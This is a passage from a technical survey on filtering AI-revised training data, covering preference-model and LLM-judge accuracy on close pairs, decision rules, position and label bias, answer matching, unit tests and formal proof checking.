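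The new reviser was more selective about which answers it changed. It improved 55.7% of the top-ranked answers it changed, a much higher share than the other revisers did. It did slightly worse than the others on some of the poorest answers because it left some of them unchanged. The evaluation is partly circular, since one of the four preference models that judged the revisions had also supplied the training labels.

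Training on the revisions helped only slightly when the original answers were already good. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from a stronger model, and it scored 7.06 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark graded by GPT-4. When they revised those answers before fine-tuning, the model scored 7.11.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train models for empathetic conversation, addressed the same problem with a simpler rule. The model rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Rewriting answers rated 4 or 5 often made them less coherent or less empathetic, so the project rewrote only those rated 3 or lower and kept the others unchanged. A rule like this saves the work of revising good answers, but it cannot catch a bad rewrite of a poor one.

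Repeated revision can also lower scores. In *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) had versions of Llama-3.1-8B revise their answers several times and scored each draft with Skywork-8B, a general-purpose preference model. Scores stalled or fell as revisions continued for models trained with standard preference methods, but rose for models the researchers had trained specifically to refine answers.

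Their benchmark results suggest that some of the decline was due to length. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, three rounds of revision cut the best standard model's win rate from 33.5% to 27.8%. But its length-corrected win rate hardly changed, going from 34.1% to 34.5%. The revised answers were probably shorter, and the judge may have scored them lower for it. For a model with only supervised fine-tuning, both measures fell.

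Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a preference model helps select training data from the revisions. Starting from the same model, they trained two versions on pairs of better and worse answers. For one, they always treated the first answer as worse and the third revision as better. For the other, they used Skywork-8B's scores to pick the best and worst of the four answers.

| After two rounds of training, answering directly | Fixed rule | Preference model |
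|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 28.4% | 45.0% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 24.9% | 38.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.5% | 48.7% |

The result on MATH is the most convincing because the problems have known answers, so the score does not depend on a judge's taste. Unlike in plain filtering, the model also learned from the rejected answers. Still, the experiment shows that using a preference model can improve results considerably over just assuming that later revisions are better.

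### Small edits are hard to score

Preference models are usually trained on pairs of independent answers. Scheurer and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of separately sampled summaries, and the answers in Nectar came from various models. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, also draws its answers from multiple models. Such answers tend to differ in many ways at once, including content, structure and tone, but a revision may differ from its original by only a sentence or two.

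If a preference model overrates a confident tone and both the original and the revision have it, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. But subtracting also leaves a smaller difference in quality to detect, and the filter works only if the remaining error is smaller than that difference.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, measured how well models judge such close pairs. For part of their test set, professional writers ranked short AI-written passages and edited versions of them. Skywork-8B agreed with the writers on 54.2% of these pairs, compared with 93% accuracy on RewardBench. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, agreed on only 37.8%, well below chance, and the reasoning models of the time did little better. Small models trained on about 1,000 AI drafts and their expert-edited versions reached 71% to 76%.

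The previous section's worked example, in which 60% of revisions are good, shows what these figures could mean for a filter. If the filter picks the better text with accuracy a, whether that text is the original or the revision, then t = a and f = 1 − a, so the net gain is a − 0.4.

| Accuracy on pairs | Where the figure comes from | Precision of the kept set | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Skywork-8B on RewardBench | 95% | 0.53 |
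| 72.6% | A model trained on expert edits, on close pairs | 80% | 0.33 |
| 54.2% | Skywork-8B on close pairs | 64% | 0.14 |
| 37.8% | GPT-4o on close pairs | 48% | −0.02 |

Accepting every revision would give a net gain of 0.20, so the filter with 54.2% accuracy lowers the net gain even though it raises precision. Under these assumptions, a filter beats accepting everything only if its accuracy is higher than the share of revisions that are good, so a better reviser requires a more accurate filter. A developer who relied on the RewardBench figure would expect a large benefit and might get none.

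A preference model's judgement tends to be more reliable when the score gap is larger. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank drafts and edits, and compared the rankings with their best model's scores on a scale of 1 to 10. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was 0.5 points or less, and 80% of the time when it was above 3 points. In a separate test on expert-edited passages, each further edit raised the median score by about 0.2. A revision that makes one improvement will therefore often change the score by less than 0.5 points, where the model predicts a writer's preference only slightly better than chance.

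In the same experiment, picking the highest-scoring of many edits helped much more than just removing the low-scoring ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 edited versions of each draft and discarded those that scored below the draft. The writers then ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best.

This may also explain why Skywork-8B was so useful to Zeng and colleagues. Their prompt let the model discard its earlier answer and write a new one, and they used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers. The answers in many of these pairs probably differed much more than a draft and a light edit would.

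Two scorers that agree on whole texts can still disagree about edits. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, studied two models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. The models' rankings of 198 papers had a correlation of 0.603. Yang and Wang then had a language model rewrite single paragraphs without changing the facts or the strength of the claims. The two models' rankings of different rewrites of the same paper had an average correlation of only 0.047.

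The scores changed by only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100 on average, and adding a single space to a paper changed them about half as much as an ordinary rewrite did. Yang and Wang first used 16-bit arithmetic, but rounding errors obscured the effect of the edits, so they had to rescore everything in 32-bit. Developers who compare a revision with its original may also need to use 32-bit arithmetic.

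These models predict acceptance and are not preference models. Yang and Wang recommend testing preference models the same way, but do not claim that they would fail. The rewrites changed only the presentation, so there may also have been little real difference in quality to find. However, Yang and Wang cite a similar result for larger changes, where two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.804 on original papers but only at 0.085 to 0.415 on the gains from revising whole papers.

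A preference model's overall benchmark score can hide specific weaknesses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some conventional preference models are right on over 90% of easy pairs but on fewer than half of hard pairs, where the differences in content are subtle. Many also score above 90% on safety but below 50% on following precise instructions, in a test where guessing among four answers would give 25%. A preference model is therefore likely to be better at filtering revisions that remove harmful content than revisions meant to meet a word limit or formatting rule. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that scores on the old and new versions of its benchmark were less closely related for existing models than for models its researchers had trained themselves, which could mean that some developers had tuned their models to the old version.

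One remedy is to train the preference model on the kind of pair it will have to judge. Scheurer and colleagues found that a model trained on 5,000 comparisons from their own data was 73.4% accurate on similar pairs, while one trained on 90,000 comparisons from an earlier data set of Reddit summaries was only 68.6% accurate. Their annotators agreed with each other about 70% of the time, so there was little room to do better. To produce pairs of closely matched answers cheaply, a developer can have a model edit an answer to make it better or worse in chosen respects, using a prompt like one in *RM-Distiller* (2026). But if the edited version is nearly always the better one in training, the preference model may learn to recognise editing rather than quality.

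### Filters in recent training reports

Recent reports that describe filtering principle-guided answers mostly use a prompted judge rather than a trained preference model. This makes sense when the aim is to follow a written document, because a judge's prompt can include the document, whereas a preference model reflects the comparisons it was trained on and needs new data to change its standard. The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues also supports using a judge, since a preference model selected transcripts less well than a judge did.

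*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes such a pipeline for the open model gpt-oss-20b. The researchers put a constitution in the model's instructions, prompted it to consider the constitution while reasoning, and had it answer questions. They kept only the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer were consistent with the constitution, then fine-tuned the model on them without the constitution in the prompt. The reasoning needs checking because the fine-tuned model learns to produce it too.

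*SIGMA* (2026) has the model judge its own answers against a specification of how it should behave. The model samples several answers with the specification in the prompt, then judges each answer against each section of the specification separately. Of the answers that pass every section, the one that scores highest on a checklist written for that prompt goes into the training data. If no answer passes every section, the method drops the prompt.

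Both pipelines filter new answers rather than rewrites of earlier ones, but the same judge could also score revisions. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar filter in a more general pipeline. The model's developers checked whether the final answers in their reasoning data could be verified automatically. For the rest of the fine-tuning data, they used a model judge to score each example for helpfulness and safety, then removed those with low scores.

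## Comparing with the original or applying a fixed threshold

SIGMA and HyperCLOVA X THINK filter answers by judging each one alone. Refine-n-Judge, the Meta pipeline that falls back on the original response, has its judge compare the revision with the original. These methods apply different standards, because a revision can be better or worse than the original regardless of whether it is good.

### Four decision rules

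Write s(o) for the original's score and s(r) for the revision's. A developer can choose among four rules:

- The pairwise rule keeps the revision if the judge prefers it to the original.
- The margin rule keeps it if s(r) − s(o) is at least some margin m.
- The absolute threshold keeps it if s(r) is at least some fixed mark T, whatever the original scored.
- The combined rule keeps it if the judge prefers it and s(r) is also at least T.

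The table applies these rules to four prompts, with scores out of 10, a margin of 1, a threshold of 7 and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Prompt | Original → revision | Pairwise | Margin | Threshold | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer slightly improved | 3 → 3.5 | Keep | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Good answer slightly worsened | 9 → 8.5 | Reject | Reject | Keep | Reject |
| Good answer left good | 8 → 8 | Tie | Reject | Keep | Tie |
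| Failure turned into success | 2 → 8 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The best rule depends on what the developer does after rejecting a revision. Suppose a tie counts as a rejection. If the developer trains on the original, the pairwise rule produces the best training answers, with an average score of 7.1, and the threshold produces the worst, with 6.9. If the developer drops the prompt instead, the order reverses. The threshold keeps three answers that average 8.2, while the pairwise rule keeps two that average 5.8, because one of them is still poor.

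The margin rule does not guarantee good answers either, since it would keep a revision whose score rose from 2 to 4. With a preference model, the pairwise rule is the margin rule with a margin of zero. A model judge can compare the two texts directly, and its choice may differ from the one implied by scoring them separately.

### Comparisons and separate scores

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily changes of style sway a judge. They had the judge choose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the new comparisons, but when the judge scored each answer separately, the rewritten one overtook the other only about 9% of the time. The four judges were open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion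 parameters, and their size made little difference.

In a second test, both answers followed their formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave the two answers identical scores in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but called only 2% to 7% of pairs a tie when comparing them directly. When one answer broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, direct comparisons became much less accurate, but separate scores did not.

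This is a serious problem for revisions, since rewriting often changes tone as well as content. It also makes the results of Refine-n-Judge harder to interpret. Cayir and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on its output beat models fine-tuned on the original data in 70% of comparisons at 8 billion parameters and 75% at 70 billion. GPT-4 judged those comparisons, and it may have favoured the same changes of tone as the filter did.

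Separate scores have the opposite weakness, as they often fail to distinguish two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score several answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values, and about 67% of pairs tied. Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although a stored reference score favoured one answer. The judge chose a side in 97.9% of those ties and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close reference scores to 94.1% for pairs with reference scores far apart.

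However, the judge was worse at finding the best of four answers when it compared every pair than when it scored each answer separately. A revision filter usually chooses between only two texts, so results from tests with two answers are more relevant.

A judge's choice between close answers may also change if the developer asks again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair, and in the worst case 56% did. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Removing sampling randomness cut the rate to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of the reversals were probably due to position.

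*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found comparisons far more reliable than scores, but for ranking whole systems. Twelve systems answered the same 24 questions, and four judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Anand estimated how reliable one judge's ranking of the systems would be with unlimited questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.986 for comparisons. For scores from 0 to 5, it was between 0.60 and 0.79 with a panel of nine judges, and between 0.80 and 0.93 with only the panel's six current models.

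### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the pairs tested. Tripathi and colleagues mostly tested changes of style, where choosing the restyled answer was a mistake. In each of Landesberg's 3,662 pairs, one answer was better according to the reference, so a tie always missed a chance to pick the better answer. Anand's rankings average over many questions, which lets errors on individual answers cancel out, but a filter has to decide on each revision separately.

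Whether comparison or separate scoring works better also depends on the strength of the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench when it compared answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, did better on MT-Bench with separate scores (81.6%) than with comparisons (75.4%).

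Comparing a revision with the original tends to raise both the true-positive and the false-positive rate. Suppose a judge gives the original and the revision the same score on 1,000 prompts, and 400 of the revisions are slightly better, 200 slightly worse and 400 no different. A margin rule would reject them all. A pairwise judge with Landesberg's 78.5% accuracy would keep 314 of the better revisions and 43 of the worse ones, which is a clear improvement.

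The difficulty is the 400 revisions that are only as good as the originals. If the judge chose at random between each of these and its original, it would keep about 200 of them and do little harm. But if it preferred the more assertive text, and the reviser usually made answers more assertive, it could keep nearly all 400. Training on them would teach the model to sound assertive without making its answers any better.

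Format may matter less after training than these tests suggest. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), judges rated 15,406 answers in five formats, including yes-or-no verdicts, two numerical scales and comparisons. The researchers selected data using one judge's ratings and fine-tuned 66 models. Training on selected data generally worked better than training on random data, but no format reliably beat another, even though the formats selected largely different examples. The experiment could not detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points, and its answers came from several models rather than from a model revising its own work.

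### Problems with scores and thresholds

Giving the judge a longer scale does little to prevent ties. Gondara and colleagues found that when judges scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Scores tied about as often as they would on a scale with only 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a scale from 1 to 5.

A better method is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. If the judge gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, its most likely score is 7 but its average is 7.4. On RewardBench, using the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. When GPT-4o's most likely scores for a pair tied, the averages identified the better answer 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues got these results by asking for a score without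 written reasoning. Written reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one score.

The margin rule is especially sensitive to noise because it subtracts one uncertain score from another. Yagubyan estimates that a single score out of 10 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which implies about 1.7 points for the difference between two scores. If the errors are roughly normal, about 12% of revisions that changed nothing would pass a margin of 1. Averaging four scores for each text would cut this to about 1%.

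A fixed threshold can favor revisions just because their prompts tend to get high scores. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts and only 26% was between answers to the same prompt, so a fixed threshold on those scores would mostly select prompts rather than revisions. Comparing each revision with its original removes this effect, because both answer the same prompt.

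Judges also tend to score generously. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 232 conference submissions from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant acceptance. They also had it compare pairs of papers and converted the results into Elo ratings. The direct ratings and the Elo ratings matched the order of human reviewers' scores about equally well. But at the fixed threshold of 6, the direct ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66.4%.

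Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's threshold on all 11,513 scored submissions so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers' scores did. Direct ratings then agreed with reviewers slightly better than Elo ratings. The direct ratings had ranked the papers well, and only their threshold was wrong. A developer should therefore set the threshold using a sample of revisions that people have checked, rather than the wording of the scale.

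### Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours a text because of where the text appears in the prompt. This bias can be as large as the differences the judge is supposed to detect. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, while the median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points.

The obvious prompt for a revision filter puts the original first and the revision second. A judge that favours the second slot would then approve too many revisions, and one that favours the first would approve too few. Judges differ in which slot they favour. On one set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong preference for the second slot in Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gondara and colleagues showed three judges the same text in both slots. Two called it a tie at least 95% of the time, but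 the third, a Nemotron model, did so only 42% of the time and usually favoured the first slot.

The layout of the prompt can change whether a judge favours the first or the second option. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of similar length. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article, whether that was the first or the second. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs.

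Stronger models tend to have less position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the difference between a judge's rate of choosing the first slot and one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested. But a judge with little bias on average can still reverse many individual verdicts when the answers are swapped. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five judges showed almost no bias on identical answers, yet one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, had ties on 32.8% of real pairs when verdicts that changed after swapping were counted as ties.

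A small test can separate the judge's preference from its bias. Let v be the strength of the verdict in favour of the first slot, q the preference for the revision and b the bias towards the first slot. Then

v = q + b with the revision first, and v = −q + b with the revision second

If the bias adds the same amount in both orders, half the sum of the two verdicts gives b and half the difference gives q.

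The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and treat disagreement as a tie, which for a filter normally means rejecting the revision. Suppose 60% of revisions are good and the judge favours whichever answer comes first. It approves 90% of good revisions and 40% of bad ones when the revision comes first, but 70% and 20% when the revision comes second.

| Position of the revision | Good kept | Bad kept | Precision | Net gain | Net gain if bad revisions do triple harm |
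|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always first | 90% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Always second | 70% | 20% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Both orders, must win twice | 63% | 8% | 92% | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Asking the judge in both orders gives the cleanest data, but it makes the filter stricter, so the net gain rises clearly only when bad revisions are especially harmful. The last row also assumes that the two verdicts on a pair are independent, which is optimistic. If they were instead as correlated as possible, every revision that won from the second slot would also win from the first, and asking twice would give the same result as always putting the revision second. Even then, asking twice means the developer doesn't need to know which slot the judge favours.

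Soumik found that this remedy raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, it lowered agreement for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because disagreement turned some correct verdicts into ties. These ties are less of a problem for a filter than for the benchmark, where a tie on such a pair is always an error. A filter that rejects ties makes an error only if the revision was better.

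Better prompts can reduce ties. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 reason step by step and score five criteria before its verdict, while still judging each pair in both orders, ties fell from 32.8% to 12.5%. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.8% with swapping the order alone to 69.5%.

Letting the judge answer "equal" is less reliable. Zarei and colleagues found that this option alone made verdicts less consistent when the summaries were swapped in six of eight settings. When the judge compared summaries one criterion at a time, adding both the option and a written analysis of each summary beforehand cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then consistently preferred one summary in only 9% to 29% of cases, so a filter that rejected ties would keep few revisions. The researchers did not test whether the more consistent verdicts agreed better with people's judgments.

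A developer can also average the judge's preferences over the two orders, as Wang and colleagues did. If the judge strongly prefers the revision in one order and slightly prefers the original in the other, the average favours the revision, whereas the pair would count as a tie under the usual rule.

### When the judge knows which text is the revision

Swapping the order does not help if the judge can tell which text is the rewrite and assumes it is better. No study here tests this directly, but experiments with labels suggest it is a risk. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of answers and then swapped the labels. Judges consistently favoured the answer labelled as new and dated 2025 over the one labelled as old and dated 1950. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found a similar effect and reports that the judges' written explanations rarely mentioned the label, so reading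 them would not reveal the problem.

The difference between 1950 and 2025 is larger than the difference between a draft and a revision, so the effect on revisions may be smaller. A developer can still easily guard against it by calling the texts A and B, removing openings such as "Here is an improved version", and leaving the critique out of the judge's prompt, since the critique lists only the original's faults. To measure the remaining risk, the developer can label the texts in a sample as "draft" and "revised", swap the labels, and count how many verdicts change. A judge may also favour its own writing, a separate bias that a later section covers.

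### Choosing a rule

The pairwise rule is best for improving existing answers when the developer can keep the original if a revision is rejected, since little is then lost. It also detects small improvements that separate scores miss. The developer should have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and check whether it is rewarding tone. If most revisions change little except the style, separate scores are safer.

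An absolute threshold suits data that must meet a fixed standard, such as a safety policy, and pipelines that drop rejected prompts. It is also useful when the revisions will train a different model, because that model's training depends on the quality of the kept answers, not on how much they improved. It works better with a judge that follows a written rubric than with a preference model, whose scores are not comparable across prompts.

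The margin rule is the more natural choice with a preference model. The model scores each text alone, so the order of the texts cannot affect the result. The margin should be larger than the score changes from trivial edits.

The combined rule suits cases where bad training examples do serious harm and the developer has more revisions than it needs. It rejects revisions that improve a poor answer only slightly, as well as those that make a good answer worse. If the developer uses the original whenever a revision is rejected, the original still needs to pass the threshold. Otherwise, poor originals will end up in the training data.

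## Correctness checks for code and mathematics

For code and mathematics, developers can often filter revisions with a verifier instead of a judge. A verifier works like an absolute threshold with only two scores, pass and fail. It usually doesn't compare the revision with the original response, so a correct revision can pass even if the original was also correct and easier to follow. In this section, a good revision means a correct one, whether or not it improves on the original.

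### Matching a final answer

Many mathematics data sets give a final answer for each problem but no worked solution. To check a revision, a program extracts the revision's final answer, often from a box that the prompt asks for. It then converts this answer and the data set's answer to a standard form and tests whether they are equal. It may compare them as text, as numbers within a small tolerance or as algebraic expressions.

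A match shows only that the final answer is correct. If a revision simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, it gets the correct answer, 1/4, and the program accepts it. Fine-tuning then teaches the model the invalid step along with the answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as a verifier error depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

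A check that looks only at final answers accepts more flawed reasoning when the answers are easier to guess. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 revisions contain sound reasoning and reach the right answer, while the other 400 contain flawed reasoning. On yes-or-no questions, about half of those 400 would still reach the right answer, so about a quarter of the 800 accepted revisions would contain flawed reasoning. If the answers were numbers and flawed reasoning reached the right one only once in a hundred tries, about 4 of the 604 accepted revisions would contain flawed reasoning.

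Wu and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that final-answer labels can teach a model to recognise a wrong solution but not to find the flaw, such as a missed boundary case. They found that a model could often locate the flaw when given a full reference solution for comparison. They then trained Qwen3-8B to give similar criticism without seeing the reference.

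The trained checker guided up to 20 rounds of revision on hard mathematics problems, and the final solutions were right 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.6% with an untrained checker. The scores the untrained checker gave rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated. The revisions were attempts at test problems rather than training data, but a developer who has worked solutions could give those solutions to a judge that filters revisions.

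Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, because the same value can be written in many ways. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct, but the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. Small details of the set-up also have a large effect. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the reference answers.

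Replacing the rules with a language model can make filtering less accurate. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 60% of revisions were correct, the rules would keep 54% of all revisions, all of them correct. The model would keep 64%, but only 79% of those would be correct, so it would keep fewer correct revisions than the rules.

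### Running unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. To filter revised programs, a developer runs each one in an isolated environment and keeps it only if it passes every test for the task. For changes to existing software, some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, which guards against breaking something else.

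Passing the tests shows only that a program behaves as expected on the tested inputs. If the tests for a leap-year function try only 2023 and 2024, a program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, even though it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. Tests also don't check readability, and they usually don't check security.

Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version has about 105. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that about 15% of an untrained model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones.

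But a program that fails extra tests may still be correct. The same study examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests during its main training runs but failed the extended ones, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, including faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Having a model write better tests does not easily solve this problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

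### Checking a formal proof

Mathematics also allows a much stricter check. The developer states a theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and the model writes a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. The kernel will reject an unsound step like crossing out the sixes, unless the checking software has a fault.

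The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026, which consists of 175,187 machine-written Lean files, shows what this guarantee covers. A critic argued that the proof was empty, partly because one of its geometric conditions was defined as "true". In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled the whole archive in 52 hours and confirmed that the condition was trivial. But a formal proof can contain steps that contribute nothing and still establish its conclusion.

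The final statement and the assumptions behind it are what matter. Schiller found that the statement was the standard one from Lean's mathematics library and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Unnecessary steps are a drawback in training data, though, and a filter that relies on the kernel will accept a rambling proof as readily as a clear one.

The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a fault, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. The other findings include warnings that may be harmless, and the same problem can appear in several variants of a benchmark.

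Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero, so a statement can look right and mean something else. Other statements leave out part of the problem. One included the inequality to be proved but left out the question of when the two sides are equal.

Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make any conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the assumptions most likely contradict each other. The researchers added the test after finding such a contradiction in a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. That statement had passed an earlier check, which translated it back into ordinary language and judged the result faithful.

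In a revision pipeline, the developer should therefore set the formal statement in advance and let the model revise only the proof. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong despite the proof checker.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 let at least three proofs from one AI prover appear valid without passing the normal kernel check. Using an up-to-date version of Lean and listing the axioms each proof depends on guard against most such problems.

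### How much filtering by correctness helps

Self-Distillation Zero (He et al.) directly tests filtering self-revisions on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The game suits a correctness filter because a short program can check any solution exactly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B criticise and revise its own attempts, then fine-tuned it on the revisions with and without a correctness filter. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on its own first attempts, also filtered for correctness.

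| Training data | Examples | Solved in one try | Solved within four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.0% | 63.9% |
| Unfiltered self-revisions | 6,500 | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Filtered first attempts | 6,200 | 55.2% | 76.8% |
| Filtered self-revisions | 5,900 | 63.0% | 81.0% |

Training on unfiltered revisions raised accuracy in one try by 11.9 percentage points, and filtering added another 10.1. In the paper's table, unfiltered revisions did worse than filtered first attempts but much better than the untrained model. The text says they did worse than the base model's first attempts, which wrongly suggests that training on them was harmful.

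If the filtered set is the unfiltered set minus the wrong revisions, removing 9% of the data nearly doubled the gain, which is a large effect for so few examples. But the two sets may have come from different samples, in which case the filter was not the only difference between them. He and colleagues tested only one model on one task for this comparison and give no margins of error, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

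Revising also helped apart from the filtering. Fine-tuning on filtered revisions beat fine-tuning on filtered first attempts by 7.8 points, even though the researchers had sampled 16 first attempts per question and kept slightly more of them as examples.

The main experiment, which produced the 6,000 verified examples mentioned earlier, used harder problems. He and colleagues started with one answer to each of 10,000 mathematics problems, about half of them correct. They told the model whether each of its answers was correct, and it wrote three rephrasings of each correct answer and three new solutions for each incorrect one, for a total of 30,000 revisions. They did the same separately with programming problems.

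After fine-tuning on the kept examples, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on eight mathematics and coding benchmarks rose 7.8 points, from 49.8% to 57.6%. Olmo-3-7B's rose 9.2 points, from 41.1% to 50.3%. Training on filtered first attempts gave smaller gains of 4.5 and 5.6 points, although it started from 60,000 generated answers rather than 40,000.

This experiment did not include unfiltered revisions, so it cannot isolate the effect of the filter. The verifier also helped with the revisions by identifying wrong answers for the model. The training examples kept the failed attempts as context, a technique that a later section covers. Qwen3-4B's answers to one set of competition problems grew from about 3,700 to 8,500 tokens, and some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

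### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests for real software are much less exact than the check in Countdown. SWE-Gym is a collection of coding tasks from GitHub, used mainly to train models as programming agents. Each task contains a code repository, a description of a problem and hidden tests from the change that solved it. Before adding a task to a collection like this, the builders check that the original fix passes the tests and that the unfixed code fails them. A task can meet both conditions even if its tests reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones.

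Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the collection with Claude and GPT models. The models examined each condition checked by the tests that the old code failed. If a model flagged a condition as possibly rejecting correct fixes, it had to write a reasonable fix and show that the tests rejected it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one such test. In one task, the description asked for a warning about an outdated feature but gave no wording, and the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence.

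Zhang and colleagues also audited 1,854 distinct fixes from Qwen3.5-9B that had passed, and found that 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% were undetermined. They counted a fix as wrong only if a Claude model and a GPT model both judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. The 26.1% is a share of the fixes that passed, so it implies a precision of at most about 74% and should not be read as a false-positive rate.

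Two of the researchers judged samples of these cases themselves without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 conditions flagged as unfair. Of 15 fixes the models counted as wrong, one researcher judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but both kinds of error are clearly common.

Tests that rejected correct fixes were more common in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding one sentence to the description raised the number of passing attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

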